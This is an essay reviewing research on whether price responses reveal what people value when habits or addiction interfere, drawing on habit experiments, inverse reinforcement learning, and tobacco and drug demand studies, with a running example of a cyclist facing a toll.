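| As before | 4 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| b raised to 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
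| Cue removed | 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

The last two columns show that an observer might not need to test a full range of prices. One price somewhat below the shared indifference price would be enough, provided that the observer could change b or h while keeping everything else fixed.

The city could raise b for the cyclist by asking her to choose for three days at a time. Each choice would then involve three tolls and three days of whatever she gets from cycling, while her habit would presumably influence her only once. Giving her more time to decide might also work. Her husband could remove the cue by putting the bicycle in the shed, though the walk to the shed would also make cycling slightly harder.

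### How secure are the assumptions?

The first method depends on the habit having a separate effect that does not grow with b. If a habit acted like extra value, the expression would be b(v + g − c), where g is the habit's contribution, and the indifference price would be v + g for any b. An agent with v = 1 and g = 3 would still have an indifference price of 4 when b rose to 3, just like agent A.

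A theory of decision-making called policy compression gives some reason to treat the habit as separate. It starts from the fact that paying attention to one's situation takes mental effort. People who cannot attend to everything save effort by leaning towards whatever they do most often. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, give the best way of choosing under such a limit as

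π*(a|s) ∝ exp[βQ(s,a) + log P*(a)].

The left-hand side is the probability of taking action a in situation s. Q(s,a) is the expected reward from doing so, β is the weight given to reward, and P*(a) is how often the person takes the action across all situations. If there are only two actions, keeping a behaviour and stopping it, this reduces to the model above. The weight β becomes b, the difference in reward becomes v − c, and h becomes the logarithm of P*(keep)/P*(stop). A habit of strength 3 corresponds to a ratio of about 20 to 1. For the cyclist, that would mean cycling on 95% of all her trips, including those to the shops and the dentist. Because β does not multiply the habit term, the term does not automatically grow with β.

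Lai and Gershman tested the theory on 200 people, who learned online which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, one key was right for all three pictures, but for two of them a second key was equally good. For those two, people preferred the key that worked for all three. In another task, one key was best for two of the pictures but not for the third. People pressed that key for the third picture more often when they had one second to respond than when they had two. The effects were modest, but they fit the idea of a push towards familiar actions that matters more when people have less chance to weigh the payoffs. The second task also suggests that giving people more time to think could be a way to raise b.

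P* is an average of the person's choices, so if a greater weight on reward changes what the person does in many situations, P* will change too, and h with it. An observer should therefore raise b on only a small share of the occasions for the behaviour, and measure the effect soon. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* gives another reason for care. In simulations based on the choices of mice, a tendency to repeat past actions increased rewards when reward-seeking had little weight, but brought no further benefit when the settings for reward-seeking were better. An agent that becomes more sensitive to payoffs might thus come to rely less on repetition.

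The habit term in policy compression also differs from a habit as defined here. It is a general tendency towards frequent actions that is present in every situation, so putting the bicycle in the shed would not remove it. Policy compression therefore supports raising b as a method better than it supports removing the cue. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* similarly distinguishes perseveration, repeating past responses regardless of the feedback, from habit, which depends more on the situation and on reward.

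Both methods also assume that the intervention doesn't change v, and an experiment with mink gives reason for caution. *Is out of sight out of mind?* (Warburton and Mason, 2003) tested six mink with food, a bath, toys and unpredictable social contact. When the mink chose which door to push, they could either see or smell the resources, or the resources were distant and screened off. Hiding the resources changed the elasticity of visits and the consumer surplus for some of them, and reduced motivation to reach the toys. Of the five measures, only the maximum price paid did not change.

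A drop in demand once the cue has gone, which the model treats as the sign of a habit, may have other causes. Warburton and Mason suggest that seeing or smelling a resource may increase an animal's motivation, or provide information that makes a visit unnecessary. Hiding the toys may have made the mink want them less while they were hidden, without any habit being involved. The same could happen to a cyclist who enjoys riding more when she has just seen her bicycle. Longer deliberation may also change the value being tested, since someone who thinks harder about a toll may change her mind about cycling.

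### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Computer scientists call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes behaviour and tries to work out the rewards behind it, usually so that it can act on a person's behalf. Two results in this field show how much an observer can learn by varying the price.

The more encouraging result comes from *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017). In their model, a person brings the same rewards to every task, such as a concern for safety, which the observer doesn't know. Each task adds other rewards, which the observer does know, and the person acts to maximise the sum of the two. Adding a known reward, which may be negative, amounts to setting a price.

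Amin and colleagues prove that two sets of rewards lead to the same choices in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. An observer can ignore this ambiguity, because adding five points to every outcome doesn't change any decision. To find the rewards, the observer gives the person a choice, for each state of the world, between staying there and moving to a reference state worth zero. Staying earns the state's unknown reward plus a known reward set by the observer. If the person stays, the sum must be at least zero, and if the person leaves, it must be zero or less. The observer then adjusts the known reward and offers the choice again, each time halving the range of possible values for the unknown reward.

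For the cyclist, this means a first toll of €8, halfway between €0 and €16. If she takes the bus, cycling is worth less than €8 to her and the next toll is €4. If she pays that, the next is €6. When the unknown rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven such tasks locate each of them to within 0.01. More states do not require more tasks, because each task can test all the states at once.

In that proof, the observer designs a convenient environment and then changes only the rewards. Amin and colleagues also consider an observer who can't change the environment, which is closer to a price test in ordinary life. They prove that some sequence of known rewards still lets this observer identify the unknown ones, with an accuracy that depends on how much the options differ in their consequences. If every option leads to the same result, the observer can't learn anything by changing prices. A slightly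 more complex version of the first proof also works with the known rewards fixed at zero and only the environment changing. So an observer can learn as much about a perfectly rational agent by changing its setting as by changing prices.

This works only if the person chooses optimally in every task. Agent B does not, because its habit leads it to perform the behaviour at prices that its value does not justify. An observer who ran the search on B, using B's most frequent choice at each price, would converge on 4 and record that as the behaviour's worth, with no sign of the error.

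Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences without assuming that the person is rational. They divide an agent into a reward function, which specifies what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the agent's skill, bias and habit. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function.

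The cyclist's choices are therefore compatible with at least three accounts of her:

- She wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her cycle regardless, which is habit in its purest form.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and her planner carries this out, so that everything she does expresses a value.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and her planner reliably picks the worst option.

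More data would not rule out any of these. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every state. The toll can be part of the state, so this knowledge includes her choices at every price.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that an observer cannot find the right account by choosing the simplest one. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its rewards. The three accounts above are among the shortest, because each can be built from the behaviour itself with a few extra instructions. A realistic account is longer because it has to list a person's actual wants and biases. Reversing both the wants and the planner in a realistic account gives another of about the same length, so the observer cannot even tell from simplicity whether she likes cycling or hates it. This part of their argument is less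 rigorous than the proof about planners, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed test of which languages are reasonable.

The two papers are compatible because they make different assumptions about the planner. Amin and colleagues assume a perfect planner and can then recover the rewards, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann assume nothing about the planner and show that choices cannot determine the rewards. The model of agents A and B falls between these, fixing the form of the planner but leaving the strength of the habit unknown. That unknown alone prevents the observer from identifying the value until they can change b or h.

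Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about a person's rewards or planning that observation alone cannot supply. They call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some of them, since they often agree on when someone is being irrational. One example is that moving a bicycle to the shed does not change how much its owner cares about the climate. Few people would dispute this, but the owner's choices could not prove it, because if she cycled less after the move, a lost cue and a weaker value would explain the change equally well.

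## Do habits respond to price?

The model of agents A and B was based on the assumption that a habit is equally strong at every price. Researchers have seldom tested this directly, because most habit experiments lower the value of a behaviour's outcome without changing the behaviour's price. Their results still suggest that a habit can persist despite a small loss and stop after a large one.

### The devaluation test

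Adams and Dickinson developed the standard test for habits in experiments with rats. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe how it usually runs:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the researchers spoil the pellets for the rat. They either let it eat its fill of them or give it lithium chloride after it has eaten some, which makes it feel sick.
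3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the researchers count its presses.
4. They compare this count with the presses rats make for food that has kept its value.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less once the food it delivers has been spoiled. After extensive training, they keep pressing, and researchers conclude that the lever and its surroundings now trigger the behaviour.

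The lever delivers no pellets in the third step because even a rat acting purely from habit might learn to press less after a few unpleasant ones. Without them, the rat can know that pressing is pointless only by combining its memory that pressing brings pellets with its memory that pellets made it sick. The comparison in the fourth step is necessary because pressing also declines whenever food stops coming.

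A toll gives the cyclist the kind of experience that this design prevents the rat from having. By the second week she has paid the toll several times, and she may be cycling less because paying was unpleasant. The closest equivalent to the rat's test would be to announce the toll and look only at what she does on the first morning.

### Four ways to make a behaviour less worthwhile

Raising a price is one of four changes that are easy to run together:

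| Change | For the rat | For the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Worse outcome | The pellets now make it sick | New buses are so clean that cycling no longer helps the climate |
| Dearer response | A pellet takes ten presses instead of one | A detour adds 20 minutes to the ride |
| Punishment | Each press also brings a shock | The police fine her for cycling on the bridge |
| Better alternative | A second lever delivers sugar water | Her employer lays on a free shuttle with coffee |

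Spoiling the food, requiring more lever presses, adding a shock and offering a second lever all reduce what a rat gains by continuing to press. An agent that simply compares payoffs should treat equally large reductions alike, but a habit might not. A rat in the habit of pressing once has no habit of pressing ten times. A shock can make the lever itself frightening, and a second lever gives the rat something else to do in the same place. Only spoiling the food leaves both the cue and the act unchanged. That makes it a good way to detect a habit, but it also means that a rat's indifference to spoiled food does not show that it would press more times for the food. A toll is closer to requiring more presses, because it makes the act itself more expensive, though paying it at a barrier may feel much like a fine.

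Experimenters sometimes make two of these changes at once. In Michiels, Man and colleagues (2026), *The neural basis of habit formation measured in goal-directed response switching*, participants chose which of two aliens to feed with a cookie. The right choice earned 100 points and the wrong one 5. When the researchers cut the 100 points to zero, the other choice still earned 5, so participants faced both a worse outcome and a better alternative.

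### Habits that store no value

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, model a habit as a tendency to repeat what one has done before in the same situation, whatever came of it. In its simplest form, the strength of a habit, H, lies between 0 and 1 and changes after every choice:

H becomes H + α(1 − H) if the agent performs the behaviour, and H − αH if it does something else.

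The constant α sets how fast habits change. Neither rule has a term for reward or price. A second, goal-directed system tracks how much each action is worth, and the agent's choice depends on a weighted combination of the two systems. Every action updates the habits, including those the goal-directed system selected, so a deliberate decision to cycle can turn into a routine.

Suppose the cyclist's H is 0.95 and α is 0.05. On the morning when the toll goes up, H is still 0.95. If she rides and pays, H rises slightly, even if the ride wasn't worth the toll. If the goal-directed system leads her to take the bus instead, H falls by a twentieth, and after 13 consecutive mornings on the bus it drops below 0.5. The model thus predicts that a price rise can weaken the habit only by first changing what she does, so a toll of €3 that she pays every day weakens it no more than a toll of €1.

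Her behaviour as a whole can still respond to the price, through the goal-directed system. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulated an agent choosing between action A, which was rewarded half the time, and action B, which never was. After 1,000 trials, the reward rates swapped. The goal-directed system soon learned that B was now better, while the habit went on favouring A until long after the swap. Goal-directed control had lost influence as the habit grew, but regained it once the agent was earning less than it could have by choosing deliberately. So a change in payoffs can alter how much a habit influences behaviour, even in a model where the habit itself doesn't respond to price.

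*On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, an editorial, sets out a rival account in which a habit stores a running estimate of how rewarding an action has been. Announcing a toll would not change that estimate, but each payment would lower it a little. If a cyclist pays the toll every day for a month without once taking the bus, her habit has grown stronger on the first account and weaker on the second.

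In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often people made a choice separately from how much it was rewarded. Choices made more often in training became stronger habits, and these habits were only weakly related to measures based on value. This is good evidence that repetition alone can build a habit, but it does not rule out habits based on value.

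### What it costs to override a habit

People often drop habits that become costly, which is puzzling if habits store no value. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, try to explain this using experiments on how cues prompt actions. In one of their own experiments, participants learned that one symbol went with red lemonade and another with yellow. Separately, they learned which key earned which lemonade. When a symbol later appeared and both keys were available, participants pressed more for the lemonade that went with it, although they had never practised pressing a key in response to that symbol.

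A cue associated with a reward often still makes people and animals work harder for it after the reward has lost some of its value. Smokers who had just had a cigarette craved cigarettes less and worked less for them, but a cue associated with cigarettes still increased how hard they worked by as much as before. Rats that had learned to avoid a food after it made them sick still worked harder for it when its cue appeared.

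Stronger treatments, however, can stop a cue from prompting a behaviour. Eder and Dignath spoiled one lemonade with a foul-tasting additive and had participants drink whatever they earned straight after each block of trials. The symbol for that lemonade then stopped prompting people to press for it. When participants could take their earnings away in bottles instead, the symbol's effect vanished in the first block but returned in the second. In rats, the cue's effect vanished when experimenters put the poisoned sugar solution into the animals' mouths, so that they could not avoid swallowing it.

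One could read this as showing that the tendency tracks value after all, only roughly. But in another experiment, with three made-up currencies, making one worthless weakened the pull of its symbol, while doubling the value of another did not strengthen the pull of its symbol, compared with a third whose value stayed the same. Eder and Dignath argue that the tendency itself stays insensitive to value and that people suppress it when doing so is worth the trouble. They draw on a theory called expected value of control, in which

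expected value of control = sum of (probability × payoff) − cost of control.

A person weighs the payoffs they expect from exerting control against the mental effort it takes. The effort is worth making to avoid a mouthful of foul lemonade, but not to avoid a slightly less attractive cigarette.

We can now work out what should happen when a price rises. Suppose that cycling is worth €1 a day more to a habitual rider than taking the bus, and that overriding the habit takes effort that she would pay €3 to avoid. At a toll of €2 she loses €1 by riding, which is not worth €3 of effort to prevent. Once the toll passes €4, she loses more than €3 by riding, and she should take the bus. If she is tired or distracted, the same effort might cost her €5:

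| Daily toll | Loss from riding | Override costs €3 | Override costs €5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2 | €1 | Rides | Rides |
| €3 | €2 | Rides | Rides |
| €5 | €4 | Takes the bus | Rides |
| €7 | €6 | Takes the bus | Takes the bus |

The habitual rider keeps cycling at low tolls and stops at high ones. But someone with no habit who values cycling at €4 a day more than the bus would also ride at €2 and €3 and stop at €5. The last column offers a way to tell them apart. When tired, the habitual rider should keep cycling at higher tolls, but the other rider has no reason to pay more than €4 unless tiredness changes how attractive she finds the ride. Eder and Dignath similarly predict that cue-driven responses should return, even for a thoroughly spoiled reward, when a task makes control more demanding.

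The researchers acknowledge that they fitted the theory to the results afterwards. The experiments also changed outcomes rather than prices, and they measured the influence of a cue, which is only one part of a six-year routine. The €4 threshold is therefore a reasonable prediction that nobody in this line of research has tested with a toll.

The theory also implies that the timing of a price matters, because people give less weight to later losses. This may be why the lemonade in bottles lost its deterrent effect. A smaller toll should be enough to interrupt the cyclist's routine if she pays it at a barrier than if it is added to a quarterly bill.

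### Higher stakes and more time to think

A high price may also make a person think harder. Psychologists often study planning with a task in which the player picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally to the other one, and aliens on either planet may hand over treasure. If a rare flight leads to treasure, a player who repeats rewarded choices will pick the same ship again, while a player who plans will switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet.

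Planning takes effort, and Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, report simulations in which planning earned no more than repetition in the original version of this task. In *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017), Kool, Gershman and Cushman therefore compared a task in which planning made choices more accurate with one in which it did not. People planned more when it helped, especially when the researchers multiplied the rewards. Higher rewards made no difference when planning did not help. People seem to think harder when doing so earns them more, and a large enough toll makes the effort worthwhile.

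*Need for cognition does not account for individual differences in metacontrol* (2022) again found that participants planned more when the stakes were high. The data were millions of times more likely if the effect existed than if it did not. In a harder version, where participants had to keep relearning how the task worked, the ratio was only about 19.

This is limited evidence about habits for two reasons. First, Kool and colleagues count repeating a rewarded action as habitual, whereas Miller and colleagues would class it as a simple form of pursuing value. Second, higher stakes do not always improve control. People tend to act when they expect a reward and hold back when they expect a punishment, even when this is the wrong response. When Algermissen and den Ouden raised the stakes for 55 people in *High stakes slow responding, but do not help overcome Pavlovian biases*, the participants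 responded more slowly but were no better at resisting these impulses.

Time matters as well as motivation. Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had 22 people practise pressing a particular key for each of four unfamiliar letters, 4,000 times over four days, then swapped the keys for two of the letters. Participants needed about 44 trials to master the new arrangement, compared with 40 when they had barely practised the old one, so the four days seemed to have created no habit.

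The researchers next controlled how long people had to respond. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared between 0 and 1.2 seconds before that tone. With less than about 0.3 seconds, participants could only guess. With 0.3 to 0.6 seconds, they often pressed the old key, and with more time they mostly pressed the correct one. Hardwick and colleagues propose that the letter makes a person prepare the old response, which a deliberate one replaces if there is time. A habit can therefore exist without ever showing in behaviour.

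A cyclist has far longer than half a second to think about a toll, so her habit would be harder to detect than the one in this experiment. The result may also be specific to the task. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* found that short response times brought out old habits when the researchers swapped the responses, as Hardwick did, but not when they devalued an outcome. According to *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), at least half of participants adjusted how much a habit influenced them depending on whether it suited their current goal, even with only 0.6 seconds to respond.

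These findings mean that raising the price can change the process an observer is trying to measure. The cyclist may be following a routine at €2 and making a decision at €4. Suppose agent B has a value of 1 and a habit of 3, and that it starts to deliberate at a price of 4, which cancels the habit completely. B then keeps the behaviour 88% of the time at a price of 2 but only 5% of the time at a price of 4, where it would have kept it 50% of the time if the habit had remained. Agent A, which has no habit, still keeps the behaviour 50% of the time at a price of 4, so raising the price is now enough to tell the two agents apart.

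But an agent with no habit, a value of 2.8 and a price sensitivity of 2.5 would also score 88% and 5%. So a sudden collapse in demand may reflect either a habit that broke or a modest value in someone very sensitive to price.

Decision times could help identify habits. Michiels and colleagues trained people over three days and showed them some of the cookies 3.5 times as often as others. When the usual choice became worthless, people were slower to switch away from it if they had practised it more, so the delay gives a rough measure of how hard it is to override a habit. If the cyclist normally takes her helmet without pausing but, when the price is €4, stands in the hall for a minute before leaving for the bus, she may be overriding a routine. Or she may just find the two options nearly equal, which also slows people down.

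### How hard habits are to produce in people

Much of the reasoning so far assumes that practice makes people insensitive to the value of an outcome, as it does in rats. By 2018 only one published experiment had shown this in humans. Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, for one day or three, and then let them eat one of the snacks until they were sick of it. Those who trained for three days were less inclined to stop pressing for that snack than those who trained for one.

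De Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to show that extra practice makes people more likely to keep responding when there is no longer any reason to. In the first, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal whenever a white rectangle warned them of an electric shock to one wrist. One group saw each signal twice and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, told the students so, and checked whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Extra practice did not make this more common. It also had no such effect in an experiment that used a loud noise instead of a shock, in a computer task where people had to hold back responses that had become worthless, or in two attempts to repeat the snack experiment.

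Two later teams also failed to reproduce the effect of longer training, but found that most people in both groups kept working for the snack they had just eaten. They concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, think it more likely that the snack had never lost its value. Participants knew nobody would make them eat what they earned, and they could save it for later. Others may have stopped eating early because they were embarrassed, or pressed keys because they were bored.

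The researchers also ran a version with money, in which one of the two outcomes changed from a gain to a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training again made no difference, and most people stopped working for the outcome that now cost them money. Those who carried on were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier teams' data, the people who seemed to act out of habit tended to be those for whom the snack had lost the least appeal.

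This is a serious problem for anyone who treats persistence after devaluation as proof of habit, but it does not show that the students had no habits. Turning a gain into a loss is a punishment, and by Eder and Dignath's reasoning, punishment gives people a strong reason to override a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues themselves doubt that this type of task can detect human habits, because nothing in it hinders deliberate control.

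Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, had more success by making control harder to maintain. Their participants steered a figure through a maze in several steps, switched often between old and new rules, and could correct their mistakes. People who had practised the old rules 600 times slipped back into them more than those who had practised 200 times, but mainly in responses made within the first second and a half. By the third second the difference had largely disappeared.

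Practice seems to create habits in people, but participants who are paying attention can usually override them. Laboratory habits are only hours or days old, though, and older ones may be harder to override, as with the regular cinema-goers who ate stale popcorn. Still, the findings weaken the case that the cyclist's colleague, who rode as often at €8 as at €1, rides out of habit. People tend to notice and act on a loss like an €8 toll, so if he has thought about it and still rides, he probably has a reason.

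### Lift doors and health insurance

Outside the laboratory, people sometimes respond to a tiny deterrent and sometimes ignore a very large one. In *Reducing elevator energy use*, Van Houten, Nau and Merrigan (1981) first posted figures for the lifts' energy use and signs encouraging people to take the stairs. Neither made any difference. They then made the lift doors take 16 seconds longer to close, and energy use fell by a third. A second experiment found that fewer people were using the lifts, which suggests that the fall was not only due to more people sharing each trip.

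Nobody measured how strong these passengers' habits were, and someone going up one floor may have worked out that the stairs were now quicker. Sixteen seconds is a large addition to a journey that takes less than a minute. The delay also came at the moment of acting, with the stairs close by, and gave people time to reconsider.

Handel (2013), in *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, studied employees of a large American firm who all had to choose a new health plan one year. In later years they stayed in the same plan unless they took action, although premiums changed a good deal. For some employees, their current plan became worse than another in every circumstance. Only 11% of them switched in the first year, even though staying cost at least $374 on average. Handel estimated that inertia would keep a typical employee in the same plan unless another was better by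 about $2,032.

Staying in a health plan is a habit only in a loose sense, since it requires no action and the choice comes up once a year. Handel's figure also covers everything that kept people in their plans, including the hassle of switching, the effort of comparing plans and inattention. Few of these employees can have thought their old plan was worth an extra $2,032. Many probably never compared the prices, and paying a premium takes no time or effort when an employer deducts it from wages. An observer who raises a price therefore needs to check that the agent has noticed the increase before treating what the agent pays as a measure of what it values.

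## What does price reveal about addiction?

Addiction is the hardest case for inferring people's values from what they will pay. Many smokers, for example, pay for cigarettes they wish they did not want. *Why increasing tobacco prices matters* (Bayly and Scollo, 2019), a review updated in December 2025, reports that about 90% of Australians who smoke regret having started and only 17% say they are happy to smoke indefinitely. If a large sacrifice were enough to show a value, most of these people would value something they regret.

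### How much do people cut back?

In rich countries, cigarettes have an average price elasticity of about −0.4, so a 10% rise in price cuts consumption by about 4%. Roughly half of that fall comes from fewer people smoking and half from the remaining smokers cutting down. Because the figure is a population average, one person may quit while another changes nothing.

Economists distinguish the short-run response to a price change, in about the first year, from the long-run response, once people have had time to adjust. *The relationship between the price and demand of alcohol, tobacco, unhealthy food* (Burton, Sharpe and colleagues, 2024) reports both for tobacco, from a meta-analysis of 22 studies, mostly in middle-income countries. Bayly and Scollo report both from an older meta-analysis of cigarette studies.

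Heroin is harder to study, because its price and purity vary and purchases are rarely recorded. In *The price elasticity of demand for illicit drugs*, Payne, Manning and colleagues (2020) found an average elasticity of −0.94, with national averages of −0.79 in the United States, −1.08 in Norway and −1.92 in Australia. In one of the American studies, Olmstead and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −0.8 both from the daily purchases of 120 regular heroin users and from an experiment in which they varied the price.

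Payne and colleagues also found that demand for illegal drugs responds more to price in the long run than in the short run. Their heroin studies include some of opium, from which heroin is made. In one of these, Liu and colleagues (1999) estimated both the short-run and long-run responses, using opium consumption in Taiwan under Japanese rule.

| Drug | Short run | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco (Burton and colleagues) | −0.31 | −0.43 |
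| Cigarettes (Bayly and Scollo) | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| Opium in Taiwan, 1914–1942 (Liu and colleagues) | −0.48 | −1.38 |

By these figures, people cut back more on heroin than on cigarettes when the price rises, but this doesn't show that they want heroin less. Someone who spends all her spare money on heroin can buy only half as much when the price doubles, however badly she wants more, so her elasticity is −1. A smoker who spends a twentieth of her income on cigarettes can pay the higher price and spend less on something else.

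### Rational addiction

In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy modelled addicts as people who plan ahead. Each cigarette adds to a stock of past use, S, which fades with time:

S next year = (1 − δ) × S this year + C this year.

C is how much the person smokes, and δ is the share of the stock that fades each year. A larger stock makes the smoker worse off overall, through ill health and tolerance, but makes the next cigarette worth more to her. Becker and Murphy assume that she foresees both effects and chooses the lifetime pattern of smoking, including none, that suits her best.

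The model implies that a lasting price rise has a growing effect. At first the smoker cuts back because cigarettes cost more. Her stock of past use then shrinks, which makes cigarettes worth less to her, so she cuts back again although the price has not moved. A simplified version shows how much this can matter:

C now = a − b × price + θ × C in the previous period.

The constant a sets the general level of smoking, b is the immediate effect of price, and θ measures how much of past smoking carries over into the present. *Cigarette Smoking in Indonesia* estimates θ at 0.625. If a price rise immediately cuts someone's smoking by two cigarettes a day, the cut grows to 3.25 in the next period and about four in the period after that. It approaches 2 / (1 − 0.625), or about 5.3 cigarettes a day.

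This version accounts only for past consumption, but a rational addict also considers the future. A smoker who expects to quit next year, when a new tax comes in, has less reason to smoke now, because part of the benefit of smoking now is that it makes later cigarettes more rewarding. Becker, Grossman and Murphy looked for this pattern in American cigarette sales from 1955 to 1985, and found that past and future prices both affected present smoking. They estimated that a permanent 10% price rise cuts smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run, while a rise lasting only one year cuts it by 3%.

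In the Indonesian data, past smoking predicted present smoking, but future smoking had no clear effect on it. *Cigarette Smoking in Indonesia* and *Are smokers rational addicts?* therefore both reject the rational model in favour of a myopic one, in which past smoking makes people want to smoke now, but they ignore how smoking now will affect their later cravings.

The gap between short-run and long-run responses also gives the rational model little support. For tobacco, the long-run elasticities in the table exceed the short-run ones by between 10% and 40%, well short of the near-doubling in the American sales data. Demand for ordinary goods also tends to be more elastic in the long run, because people need time to notice a price change and adjust to it. However, the figures are evidence against a rival account that Bayly and Scollo describe, in which the far-sighted part of a person keeps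 losing to a part that loves smoking. On that account, smoking should fall sharply after a price rise and then drift back up.

Regret is a more serious problem for the rational model, because people who foresaw everything would rarely regret having started, yet nearly all smokers do. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Köszegi, 2001) showed that a smoker could look ahead, respond to announced taxes much as Becker and Murphy predict, and still keep smoking more than she had planned to. A similar response to price therefore doesn't show whether a smoker is following her plan or repeatedly failing to follow it.

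### Rewards for stopping and punishments for continuing

Addicts also respond to what they could have instead of the drug. Contingency management is a treatment that pays people for abstaining. Higgins and colleagues (1994) tested it with 40 people dependent on cocaine. All of them received counselling, and half also earned vouchers for clean urine tests. The first clean test earned $2.50, each consecutive one earned $1.25 more than the last, and a failed test reset the value to $2.50. Someone who passed every test for 12 weeks earned nearly $1,000. Over 24 weeks, the longest unbroken period of abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and six weeks without.

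The vouchers put a price on cocaine, since anyone who used it lost the next voucher and the higher rate they had built up. The sums were small compared with the other losses from a cocaine addiction, but losing them was certain and quick. Giannotti, Mottarlini and colleagues (2022), in *Oxytocin and orexin systems bidirectionally regulate the ability of opioid cues*, note that the treatment has a relatively low long-term success rate for opioid addiction and that some people do not respond to it.

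Their own experiment shows how much a drug's apparent worth can depend on the alternatives. They trained rats to press one lever for food and, later in the same session, another for heroin, and raised the price of each in steps from one press to 1,958. Using the exponential demand equation, they found that the rats' heroin consumption was less sensitive to price than their food consumption. But in most experiments where rodents must choose between a drug and an equally priced natural reward, such as food or the company of another animal, they mainly choose the natural reward.

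One likely reason for the difference is that Giannotti and colleagues' rats could eat as much as they liked in their home cages but could get heroin only by pressing for it. They also had two hours a day to earn heroin and only half an hour to earn food. The rats may therefore have worked so hard for heroin partly because they had no other source of it.

Some animals keep taking a drug even when it hurts. Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza (2004) let rats take cocaine for about three months, then tested whether each rat kept trying when a signal showed that no cocaine was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it continued when cocaine came with an electric shock. They counted a rat as showing a sign of addiction if it scored in the top third on that test. About 17% showed all three signs and 41% showed none. If the signs were unrelated, we would expect about 4% and 30%,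 so they seem to occur together. The 17% figure itself means less, because it depends on the choice of the top third as the cutoff.

While rats were seeking cocaine, Vanderschuren and Everitt (2004) played a tone that the animals had learned to associate with shocks. Rats with little experience of cocaine sought it less when they heard the tone, but rats with long experience carried on. In a control group, rats with long experience of working for sugar still held back, which suggests that long practice alone did not make the cocaine-seeking rats ignore the threat.

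In the first of these experiments, the rats that withstood shocks also tended to work hardest for a dose. Perhaps they noticed the shocks but wanted cocaine more. If so, it would be wrong to call them compulsive or to say that punishment no longer affected them.

### Is drug-taking goal-directed?

Hogarth (2020) defends this simpler explanation in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*. On this account, people take drugs because they expect a large benefit from them, especially when they are anxious, miserable or in withdrawal. Severely addicted people expect a larger benefit than others do, so they pay more.

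Much of the evidence comes from devaluation tests. In several of them, smokers learned that one response earned points towards tobacco and another towards chocolate. The researchers then made tobacco less attractive by letting the smokers smoke their fill or showing them health warnings. When they chose again without seeing what they had earned, the smokers picked tobacco less often, as Hogarth's account predicts.

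Hogarth reviewed 11 such tests in drug users, some with drug rewards and others with snacks, money or the avoidance of shocks. Eight found no sign that drug users, or the more dependent among them, were more prone to habit. In the other three, the participants who seemed habitual had also learned less about which response produced which outcome. They may have kept making a worthless response because they had not been attending to the task.

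The case for habit is stronger in rats. In four experiments, rats learned to work for a drug and for food in separate sessions. They worked less for the food after it was spoiled, but spoiling the drug had no such effect. Hogarth points out that rats usually show such habits only when they have a single lever, and that they cut back as soon as their responses produce the spoiled drug again. Drug users outside the laboratory have many other things to do and usually get the drug they seek, so these habits may play little part in their lives.

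In *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, Hogarth and Field (2020) review four studies that made choosing a drug less worthwhile by withholding the reward, delaying it or improving the alternative. People chose the drug less often in all four. In three of the studies, how dependent they were made no clear difference to their response. In the fourth, the more dependent smokers cut back more steeply as the alternative improved, because they had chosen tobacco so often to begin with. These results count against the view that addiction makes people insensitive to such changes, which predicts that the most dependent users would respond least.

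This evidence is weaker than the tally suggests. Three of the four studies of cost tested students who smoked or drank, and the other tested 51 people dependent on cocaine. The costs were also mild. The devaluation tests seldom detect strong habits in anybody, as Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found. Hogarth and Field themselves describe an exception in which people imagined having responsibilities the next day, and the more dependent ones reduced their demand for the drug less. Tests that use an immediate price may therefore miss the kind of cost that addicts neglect most.

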